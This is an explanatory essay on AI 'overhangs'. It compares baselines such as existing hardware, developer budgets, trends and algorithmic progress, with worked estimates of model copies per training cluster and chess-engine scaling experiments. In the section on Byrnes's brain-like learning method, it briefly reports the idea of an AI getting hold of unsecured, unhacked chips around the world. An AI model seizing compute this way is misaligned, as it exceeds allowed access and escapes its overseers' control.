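# What an AI overhang is measured against

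## What does "overhang" mean, and why does it need a baseline?

An AI overhang is a gap between the present state of AI and another state that people could reach quickly. That other state might be a much larger model, many more copies of an existing model, or the same model doing better work because somebody has learned how to use it. People who study the risks of AI care about overhangs mainly because a jump within a few weeks would give companies, safety researchers and governments less time to react than gradual progress to the same point.

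"Overhang" has no settled meaning, and much of the disagreement is about the baseline, the state that the present is compared with. Two people can accept the same facts about chips, budgets and algorithms and still disagree over whether there is an overhang, because one uses what existing hardware could do as the baseline and the other uses what a past trend predicted.

### Basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on a large body of data. Inference means using the trained model, for instance to answer a question.

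Compute is the amount of calculation that either activity takes. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Training Llama 3, a language model from Meta, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the Meta engineer Horace He in *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*. Numbers this large are easiest to compare by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run of 10^27 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10^25.

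Training a model takes far more compute than running it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates the difference for the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. It is a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about overhangs. According to the post, Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and one such GPU can produce about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second from the finished model. If each copy has to produce 40 tokens a second, one GPU can run 50 copies, and the cluster that trained the model can run about 1.2 million.

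Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Computing Overhang* (2024) cites an example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. That is 3 orders of magnitude from hardware and 4.6 from algorithms, so counting only hardware would miss more than half of the improvement, even on a logarithmic scale. This is a single case from outside AI, but it shows why some writers combine both kinds of progress into one figure, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date.

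### What people compare with what

In March 2023, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained in a short post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, that he had recently seen researchers use several definitions of "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang". When he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists.

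Stein-Perlman thinks this most common answer is not a useful concept. He explained to a reader that a developer with arbitrarily good methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so in that sense there has presumably been enough hardware for years. A claim about hardware is therefore useful to a forecaster only if it specifies a level of algorithms. He added that forecasts and decisions depend on how much hardware developers are using and how much a single developer could use if it wanted to, not on the global supply.

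If the term had to have one official meaning, he would say that there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. But he thought it better for people to define the term whenever they use it, or else avoid it. One reader's reply supported this view by listing seven things they had used the word to mean, including the chance of a breakthrough by a few hackers in a garage, the amount of easy progress that researchers have overlooked, and how quickly somebody would slim down a powerful system once it existed.

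Another commenter defended a meaning close to the one Stein-Perlman had dismissed, arguing that it seems intelligible and strategically important to ask whether researchers are one or a few easy insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than the largest training runs so far. This version avoids his objection because it concerns methods that people might soon find, not all the methods that could exist. But the commenter admitted that it requires a guess about research luck, since even someone who knew every possible design would not know how long researchers would take to find the good ones.

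Definitions of "overhang" differ in what they compare. Some compare existing hardware with what a powerful AI system needs. *Hardware overhang*, by the forecasting group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time the software arrives, and devrandom prefers that definition as the original one. Others compare algorithms on the same hardware. The LessWrong wiki defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms get far more out of existing computers than the old ones did. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by the LessWrong user hippke (2020), similarly describes sufficient compute with suboptimal algorithms.

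Stein-Perlman's candidate belongs elsewhere because it compares the training runs developers do with the ones they could do. He broadened it a little in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), an essay for AI Impacts, where the size of an overhang depends on how much more capable leading labs could soon make their systems, especially with larger training runs, if they wanted to and were allowed to. In 2020, Andy Jones described a related idea, in which the ability to build transformative AI has gone unused for some time because nobody has realised it exists.

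A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that people often use "overhang" to compare the compute needed to train a model with the compute needed to run it. By the reader's estimate, GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train and can run on about eight, a ratio of 1,250, or 3.1 orders of magnitude. The ratio also grows with size, since a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train and only three times as much to run. AI Impacts replied that people had used the word this way, but thought the usage had become less common. It doubted that small changes in the ratio should affect anybody's decisions, and thought the absolute amount of compute needed for inference was probably more important.

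Whether there is an overhang can depend on which comparison is used. A world could have plenty of chips, poor algorithms and cheap inference while every large developer is already training the biggest model it can. That world has an overhang on three of the comparisons but not on Stein-Perlman's.

### Before and after human-level AI

A commenter under *Taboo "compute overhang"* pointed out that people also disagree about when the period of fast progress begins. Some mean the period after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as able as a human in all areas. Others think the acceleration starts earlier. The commenter therefore proposed two concepts.

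A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that somebody could invent an algorithm that leads to AGI before developers have scaled training runs to the largest size they could reach in a short time. This could happen in two ways. Current algorithms, with obvious adjustments, might be good enough to reach AGI with less scaling than an effort on the order of the Manhattan Project would provide. Or current algorithms might fall short even at that scale, but researchers might be close to finding important insights, and scaling would then be enough to reach AGI.

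A post-AGI overhang is the room for improvement left when the first AGI arrives. Its builders will probably have used algorithms that are far from optimal, and an AGI that helps with AI research might find much better ones. The commenter first described the overhang as a gap between the compute that went into the first AGI and "more efficient designs", which are not a quantity. Stein-Perlman could not make sense of this and asked what the compute was being compared with. The commenter conceded the point and redefined the overhang as the gap between the intelligence that people get from the compute they first use to build AGI and the intelligence that the AGI could get from the same compute after a few rounds of software improvements.

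Whether hurrying AI along would reduce the overhang can depend on which of the two concepts is meant. Under the pre-AGI concept, AGI being very near counts towards an overhang, since very short timelines with current algorithms are one of the two ways of being in one. The commenter observed that shorter timelines imply a smaller overhang under the post-AGI concept, presumably because an AGI that arrives early has less compute on which to improve.

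### The parts of a complete claim

A claim about an overhang is complete when it states the quantity being measured, the baseline it is measured against, what stays fixed, who could close the gap, and how fast they could close it.

The choice of quantity matters even for people who agree on everything else. The estimate of 1.2 million copies is based on how fast the chips can produce text. A commenter objected to devrandom that memory would run out first. Every running copy needs its own memory for the text it is working on, and if that took up half of all the memory in use, a million copies would need almost a million GPUs. The cluster's vast surplus, as measured by speed, would then be much smaller when measured by memory.

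When people describe an overhang, they most often leave out what stays fixed. Algorithms are the obvious example, after Stein-Perlman's objection, but data can matter as much. Nathan Barnard (2022), in *AI overhangs depend on whether algorithms, compute and data are substitutes or complements*, uses the economist's idea of a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output. If output is the sum of two inputs, a + b, one more unit of a adds the same amount however much b is available. If output is the smaller of the two, min(a, b), as when every worker needs a sewing machine, spare machines add nothing until more workers arrive, and each new worker puts one of them to use. Barnard argues that the concept of an overhang makes sense in the second kind of case, where a stock of one input raises the return to adding the other, but not really in the first.

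For language models Barnard turns to a formula from the Chinchilla paper, a study by DeepMind of how to train such models efficiently:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Loss is a measure of error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Barnard reads the formula as closer to min(a, b) than to a + b. The algebra partly supports this reading, because with D fixed, the loss never falls below B/D^β + E, however large the model grows. If a developer closes a thousandfold gap in compute without acquiring new data, it closes a much smaller gap in performance.

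Stein-Perlman notes that a sudden fall in the cost of compute could let labs scale up quickly even if nobody had been holding them back. His definition includes the words "were allowed to", so it covers compute that a lab could obtain but may not lawfully use. He adds that the overhang behind a legal limit on training does not matter if the limit is stable and labs cannot evade it, because they never get to do what they would have done without it.

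A single company, a government and an AGI improving its own software have very different means for closing the gap, and a gap that none of them can close is only a ratio. How fast the gap could be closed depends partly on the size of the step. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that each further tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing its product. Experience may also matter. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the lab did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he does not know how much better.

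Given a quantity and a baseline, the size of the gap in orders of magnitude is

gap = log10(baseline / actual)

The gap is zero when the two are equal and negative when the actual value is above the baseline.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, which is the size of run that the trend from earlier years predicted. The developer could rent enough chips to use 10^26 FLOP this quarter, and all the world's AI chips together could supply 10^28 FLOP in the same quarter. Algorithms, prices and law stay the same.

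| Baseline | Training compute | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Who could close it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer could rent | 10^26 FLOP | 1 | The developer, this quarter |
| What all AI chips could supply | 10^28 FLOP | 3 | Nobody, unless one user gets control of all the chips |
| What the trend predicted | 10^25 FLOP | 0 | There is nothing to close |

The developer is the same in every row. Measured against all the compute in the world, the overhang is three orders of magnitude, but two of those lie between what the developer could rent and what the whole world owns, and no one can close that gap in a quarter. The run is exactly on trend, so there is no overhang relative to the trend, even though the developer could still train with ten times as much compute before the quarter ends. If the algorithms can change too, and a ready-to-use method gives the same performance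 with a tenth of the compute, the gap in the first row becomes two orders of magnitude of effective compute.

Arguments about AI overhangs mostly use five baselines: what existing hardware could do, what well-informed developers would spend, what a past trend predicts, what would have happened without a pause, and what a skilled user could get from a finished model.

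## Is there an overhang whenever enough hardware already exists?

One baseline is what existing hardware could do. AI Impacts uses this baseline when it defines an overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. People could switch that hardware to the new use, so there would probably be a great many powerful systems soon after the first. AI Impacts contrasts this with a world where the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI would cost a lot to run and would stay rare.

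The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in much the same way in *Superintelligence* (2014), when he discussed how long AI would take to get from the human level to far above it. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the formula behind his answer. The rate of change in intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom calls these optimization power and recalcitrance. Hardware could make recalcitrance low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. For Bostrom, a hardware overhang exists when the computing power to run vast numbers of fast copies is already there by the time human-level software arrives. He did not think this was certain. A program that starts out on a PC could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, but one that already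 fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

If software turned out to be the harder problem, enough hardware would already exist when the software was ready. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, imagine chips improving for decades while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely difficult to find. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reports an argument he made with Carl Shulman about both possibilities. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will run near the limit of what its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for extra copies. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have kept improving after it was good enough, and the builders can run many copies at once. Sandberg concluded that anyone pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and then improve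 very abruptly.

### Three meanings of "could"

Whether the hardware is enough depends on the algorithms it will run. "What existing hardware could do" might mean what it could do with the algorithms people know today, with those plus any that researchers are likely to find soon, or with the best possible algorithms, whether or not anyone ever finds them.

Suppose a developer's cluster can supply 10^27 FLOP to a single training run, and a human-level system would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. The cluster is ten times too small. The price of AI performance is a rough guide to how much compute better methods might save in the near future. In a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That is the cost of using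 models, and it has fallen partly because of cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, so the compute needed for training may fall more slowly. If it fell as fast, a hundredfold saving would take a little under two years.

The gap is the compute the cluster can supply divided by the compute the system needs. Nobody knows how much compute the best possible algorithms would need, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has guessed that human-level AI needs a thousandth of what went into the language models of 2022. If a large training run that year took about 10^24 FLOP, his guess comes to about 10^21 FLOP. If he is right, the best possible algorithms would need no more than that.

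| Algorithms that count | Compute a human-level system would need | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Known today | 10^28 FLOP | −1 |
| Likely to be found within two years (a hundredfold saving) | 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
| Best possible (if Byrnes is right) | 10^21 FLOP or less | 6 or more |

Depending on how much computing power human-level AI needs, the same cluster could be ten times too small, ten times larger than necessary, or at least a million times larger than necessary. For chess, people can measure such a gap in hindsight by running modern programs on old computers, but they can't do this for human-level AI because no finished program exists.

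### How many copies a training cluster can run

When a model already exists, its algorithms are known, so a short calculation can estimate how many copies the developer could run on the hardware that trained it.

A language model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to produce one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about three times as much per token, since the computer also has to work out how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. If the run lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T FLOP every second. A copy that produces r tokens a second needs 2Nr FLOP every second, and dividing one by the other gives

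copies = (6ND/T) / (2Nr) = 3D/(T r)

The number of parameters cancels out. A larger model takes more compute to run, but training it on the same data in the same time requires a proportionally larger cluster. If training uses 15 trillion tokens and takes 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 520,000 copies, which is 5.7 orders of magnitude more than one. The number is so high because the cluster had to process 1.7 million tokens a second to finish training in 100 days.

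Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, at least by the estimate in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025). The estimate is based on a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, which works out to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, or 8.3 a second.

devrandom's estimate of 1.2 million copies used a different method, starting from the speed of one GPU, and assumed 40 tokens a second for each copy. The formula gives the same 1.2 million if training took about 11 days. That is much less than 100 days because a model with 70 billion parameters is small for a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. The largest version of Llama 3, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have kept the same cluster busy for roughly 69 days, and the cluster could then run about 190,000 copies of it at 40 tokens a second. So the size of the model does matter when the cluster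 is fixed, because a larger model takes longer to train.

These figures assume that chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train it, but they are usually less efficient when running it. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses only 5 to 30 percent of the chips' full speed. If training used 40 percent, the estimate of 520,000 copies would fall to between 65,000 and 390,000. Long texts reduce efficiency further, because memory then limits speed more than arithmetic does. One of devrandom's readers calculated that for a model with 100 trillion parameters, a million copies would take on the order of 10 million GPUs, even if each copy's working memory were only 1 percent of the size of the model.

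Reasoning at length also takes a lot of compute. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. To keep up with one person, it would have to produce between 28 and 280 tokens a second. At those rates, the example cluster could do the work of between 19,000 and 190,000 people on such tasks. With the highest token use and the lowest efficiency, it could still do the work of about 2,300 people.

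Some published estimates are much higher. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky calculated that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He counted total calculation, whereas the formula above counts calculation per second. By his method, the compute from the example's training run could run about 143,000 copies for a year at 10 tokens a second. Getting to 300 million would take about 2,000 times as much training data. Karnofsky based his figure on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain to estimate how much compute training would take. In that forecast, training takes far more compute, relative to running, than it did for a model like Llama 3.

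In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the clusters projected for about 2027. Running even one million copies at ten times human speed would require a cluster about 19 times as fast as the one in the example.

Running the copies also costs money. A developer that owns its cluster can run copies on it as soon as training ends, though it may prefer to start training its next model. One that rented the cluster may have no money left, and would have to raise the same amount again to run its 520,000 copies for another 100 days.

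### Why nearly every large model has this overhang

If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens and each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, the formula gives a single copy only if training takes about 143,000 years. Any developer that trains a model on trillions of tokens in a few months therefore has enough hardware to run thousands of copies when training ends. If an overhang means that enough hardware exists to run many copies, nearly every large model has one.

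This weakens half of Sandberg's argument. He assumed that a project working at the limit of its hardware would have little left over to run copies, which is true if running the system takes most of the computing power. But if training takes most of it, the project can be at its limit on the last day of training and have room for half a million copies the next day. The number of copies can therefore jump even if software hasn't lagged behind hardware.

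AI could still be rare and expensive, as in AI Impacts's alternative, but only in special circumstances. The system might do well only when many thousands of copies work together on each problem. Or it might be an emulation of a scanned brain, which nobody has to train, so its builders might have only enough hardware to run one.

One objection in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* is that people would already have used any hardware that was cheap and helpful. One participant found it surprising that a project would reach human level without using a lot of hardware, since hardware can partly replace good software. Another replied that AI's ability to use such resources might jump, perhaps because less capable systems cannot read at all, but admitted that the jump would itself need explaining. The objection has held up well for training, since developers of language models were using huge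 clusters and much of the text on the internet long before their models were as able as people.

It works less well against copies, because nobody can run copies of a model before it exists. But the chips that will run a new model are mostly busy running older ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its AI could do, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. So when a new model replaces an old one, the main change is in how capable each copy is. If the new model is only slightly better, hundreds of thousands of copies on the first day will make little difference.

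If the model is the first that can do AI research as well as a person, its copies could make an enormous difference. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI labs employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers, so 520,000 copies would outnumber them by about fifty to one. But the copies might not get fifty times as much done. Some of devrandom's readers pointed out that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that adding a million workers to a world of 8 billion people may not change much. devrandom answered that one copy can pass on whatever it learns to all the others at once, which people cannot do.

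### Byrnes's case for a method that needs little hardware

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a much larger overhang. He thinks language models will never become AGI, which will instead come from a learning method closer to the human brain's. His main evidence is the brain itself. He describes the cortex, its outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units, and the design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome. This one design has produced farming, science and rockets, though it did not evolve for any of them. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that nobody has found yet.

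Byrnes guesses that a system using it would need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to run at human speed and to learn everything from scratch. If he is right, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems almost as soon as the first one exists. Unlike the copies in the earlier calculation, which all run on the cluster that trained the model, these would run on chips all over the world that people had bought for other purposes. The developer would have to rent those chips, or the AI would have to get hold of them. He lists chips that nobody has hacked, secured or bid up in price among the opportunities such an AI could exploit. Bostrom expected competition to slow this kind of expansion, because investors would bid up the price of computing until an extra copy cost about as much as it earned. If only one project had the software, it might pay less.

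Today's chips might not suit a brain-like method. When a reader raised this, Byrnes answered that GPUs would not be the ideal design but would work well enough after some effort on the software. GPUs were originally made for graphics and have already been adapted to other uses. He expected researchers to make that effort early, while the method still looked unimportant. Another reader agreed that the method could probably be adapted to GPUs but thought this could add years if its first version ran very inefficiently. A moderate loss of efficiency would not remove the overhang. If GPUs ran the method at 1 percent of the efficiency Byrnes expects, the number of copies they could run would fall from hundreds of millions to millions.

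The brain's existence is good evidence that some method like this is possible. It is weaker evidence that a single gaming GPU would be enough, because that depends on how much calculation a brain does, which Epoch AI notes is hard to pin down. Using a common figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, Epoch AI calculated that the chips OpenAI had for inference in 2025, equivalent to 480,000 H100s (a powerful data-centre GPU), could run only about 100,000 brains. That is four or five H100s per brain, not counting the computation needed for learning. Byrnes also claims that all of the brain's learning would fit on similar hardware, but does not defend this in the essay.

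Byrnes argues that a powerful learning method could exist without anyone having found it yet. He concedes that profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and he thinks a learning method could be like that too. He expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools, like Google. If they can do more than that, they might find a brain-like method sooner than the 5 to 25 years he thought likely for AGI. He was not sure he would care who found it, because his concern was what would happen afterwards.

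Byrnes also considers the objection that progress would be gradual because developers would use AI's speed, scale and copying to make up for its weaknesses before it reached human level. He replies that gradual progress needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and that he cannot think of one for a brain-like method. This is hard to assess because nobody has seen such a method. His conclusion that enough hardware would already exist depends less on this dispute than his prediction of a sudden jump does, because the chips would still be there even if the new method took ten years to mature.

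### Does anything depend on there being "enough"?

Stein-Perlman objected that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI, so it doesn't matter whether "enough" exists. This seems right as an objection to the best-possible reading. If Byrnes is correct about the gaming GPU, the world has had enough hardware for many years, and it made no difference because nobody knew the method. The claim that enough hardware exists would then have been true throughout those years and would stay true whatever happens next, so it couldn't help anyone forecast when AI will advance quickly.

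One can reply that the chance of finding such a method soon does matter. Imagine two worlds with identical chips. Researchers have a 20 percent chance of finding a brain-like method next year in the first world and a 0.01 percent chance in the second. The last row of the table gives both worlds the same gap, because the best possible algorithms are the same in both, but the first world has much more reason to prepare.

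The amount of hardware also affects how good the new method has to be. *Superintelligence 27*, the same reading group's guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's book, says that with more hardware, people probably need less understanding to build machine intelligence and can rely more on brute force. In the example with the table, a cluster of 10^27 FLOP needs a method ten times better than today's, while a cluster of 10^28 needs no new method. Both clusters are vastly larger than the best possible algorithm would require, so asking whether there is "enough" hardware would miss this difference.

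The defensible claim is therefore about how likely researchers are to find a method within a certain time, and how much hardware that method would need. Byrnes comes fairly close, with one gaming GPU and 5 to 25 years, and people who disagree can dispute either number. The calculation of copies is also defensible, since it uses only methods that developers already have.

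## Does the size of an overhang depend on how it is measured?

Running a modern program on an old computer shows what the old hardware could have done with later algorithms. But even when the old and new programs both exist, the size of the gap between them depends on the performance level and hardware the researcher picks for the comparison.

### A modern chess program on old computers

Chess suits this kind of test because it has a long history of programs and a standard measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2850.

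For *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. This didn't require old computers, because limiting the number of positions a chess program searches before each move has much the same effect as a slower processor. hippke then used old benchmarks to convert search speeds into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into years.

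The chess engine Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, released in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. With better algorithms, an ordinary desktop computer could have played like the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him. hippke put the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years. One reviewer took this to mean that any progress in algorithms implies an overhang.

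That was the widest gap. It was smaller on the 386 computers of the late 1980s, because a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm. The gap also depended on the program. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s Pentium, and some old machines could not run a large network at all. On modern hardware, neural-network programs can beat conventional ones. The best algorithm for a new computer may therefore be a poor choice for an old one, so "modern algorithms" is too vague a baseline.

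hippke redid the measurement a year later. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke looked up how many positions Stockfish searches per second on real old processors, instead of estimating this from MIPS. The date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov moved from 1994 to 1997. Home chess programs actually got there around 2006, so the gap was about ten years, whereas hippke now thought the first graph had shown something more like 15. Both versions ran Stockfish unchanged. hippke guessed that programmers could have made it a few times faster on old machines if they had tried.

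The new data also show that a difference in Elo points has no fixed equivalent in compute. Halving the number of positions Stockfish 8 could search per move lowered its rating by 14 points when it started from 17.5 million, but by 335 points when it started from about 8,500. Even a sixteenfold cut in compute near the top of the range lowered the rating by only 97 points.

### Slowing the new program down or speeding the old one up

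hippke returned to the subject because of a prize. In July 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a careful experiment on how much chess programs had improved. His difficulty was that programmers write for the computers of their own time. Some of a new program's advantage comes from better methods that would have helped on any machine, and some comes from being well adapted to a big one.

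Christiano proposed measuring two ratios. The scale-down ratio is the smallest fraction of the old program's original hardware that the new program needs to beat the old program running on all of it. The scale-up ratio is how many times more compute the old program needs to beat the new program running on modern hardware. In his made-up example, the new program needs only 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The gap between the same two programs would then be two orders of magnitude by the scale-down ratio and four by the scale-up ratio.

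The scale-up ratio is larger in this example because it includes adaptation to bigger computers. The scale-down ratio mostly excludes this adaptation, but it can understate progress if people have stopped trying to improve programs for small machines. Something like this seems to have happened in chess. hippke said that developers test new versions of Stockfish in fast games, at a few million positions per move, and compete in longer ones. As far as hippke knew, nobody tunes the program for slower computers.

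hippke's first experiment resembled Christiano's scale-down test. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke tried scaling in both directions. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Going the other way, Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about 1/27 of its compute, although hippke played only ten games to check this. The ratios nearly agree, so over eight years adaptation seems to have made little difference.

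It mattered more over a longer period. On a modern computer, hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the 1990s, and found that Stockfish 13 could match it with 1/800 of the compute. When both programs had the same time on the same modern server, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 rating points behind.

hippke did not measure how much compute Rebel would need to draw level, but a rough estimate is possible. Moving from a 1990s Pentium to the modern machine gave Rebel about 200 times as much compute and 274 more points, or 36 points per doubling. At that rate it would need another 26 doublings, or roughly 70 million times as much compute. The ratings come from two different lists, so this could be far off. But even at 70 points per doubling, a rule of thumb among chess programmers, Rebel would need about 11,000 times as much.

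| Comparison | Ratio of compute | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 13, slowed down to match Stockfish 3 | 27 | 1.4 |
| Stockfish 3, sped up to match Stockfish 13 | 32 | 1.5 |
| Stockfish 13, slowed down to match Rebel 6 | 800 | 2.9 |
| Rebel 6, sped up to match Stockfish 13 | about 70 million (estimate) | 7.8 |

The choice of rating list matters as well. On a list that compares many programs, Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead of Stockfish 3. In the Stockfish team's own tests it was 631 points ahead, because playing a program against its own earlier versions exaggerates the difference. Home computers became about eight times faster between the two versions, which added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating. Hardware therefore accounts for half of the improvement by the first list and 30 percent by the team's tests. For Rebel, hippke attributed only 23 percent of the improvement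 over about 25 years to hardware. hippke concluded that no fixed percentage would be right, since each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last.

Some of Christiano's readers doubted that any of this would carry over to AI in general. One thought he had picked a field with unusually slow and steady progress, and that in other fields a single paper might cut the compute needed for a problem by 20 orders of magnitude. Another said that neural networks were too different from older chess programs. Christiano replied that he had seen no evidence that progress in neural networks was unrelated to progress in other software.

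### How much better algorithms have helped language models

Language models now offer more direct evidence. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data on hundreds of published models to estimate that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their main model treated the saving as the same for small and large training runs. They had checked whether new algorithms also change how quickly performance improves with compute, and judged that effect negligible. However, in its summary of the study, which has the same title, Epoch AI acknowledged that the value of an innovation depends on the scale of the model.

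Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training models themselves. They compared the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. They trained small versions of both on the same web text, with up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + a / C^0.067

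Transformer: loss = 1.9 + b / C^0.093

C is training compute, a and b are constants, and 1.9 is the error that would remain however much compute a developer used. The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C. Dividing that by C gives the Transformer's advantage:

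advantage = k × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k × C^0.39

where k is another constant. Every hundredfold increase in compute makes the advantage about six times larger. This is Christiano's adaptation to bigger computers in a simple form. The algorithm stays the same, and its measured superiority grows because people run it on more hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues found that their modern Transformer had a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM at a level of performance that a Transformer can reach with about 10^15 FLOP. Counting other innovations, they estimated a total gain from 2012 to 2023 of only about 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they would expect from ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the largest models of 2023, they estimated a gain of about 3,360-fold. By these estimates, the same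 eleven years of research helped developers with a lot of compute far more than those with little.

Most of the gain at the larger scale comes from two changes. The move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounts for a factor of 3.7. All other changes together account for a factor of 2.6.

The yearly rate of progress also depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The algorithmic advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Someone using LSTMs as the baseline could therefore measure fast algorithmic progress for years even if nobody discovered anything new.

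The exact figures are uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters, though. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers on mixture-of-experts models, one of which estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. If so, the rate of progress compared with ordinary Transformers is not zero. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports other changes to training whose advantage over standard Transformers increases with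 scale.

### Small models and adding up separate gains

People still try to improve small language models, but not old chess computers. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model has about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) calculated that algorithms for models of this size have improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 30-fold in all.

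Here people have kept working on the old task, so neglect can't explain the low figure. The speedrun may even overstate progress, because some of the contestants' tricks seem to work only at one model size. The gains were slightly larger for smaller models, whereas the switch to Transformers helped larger models more.

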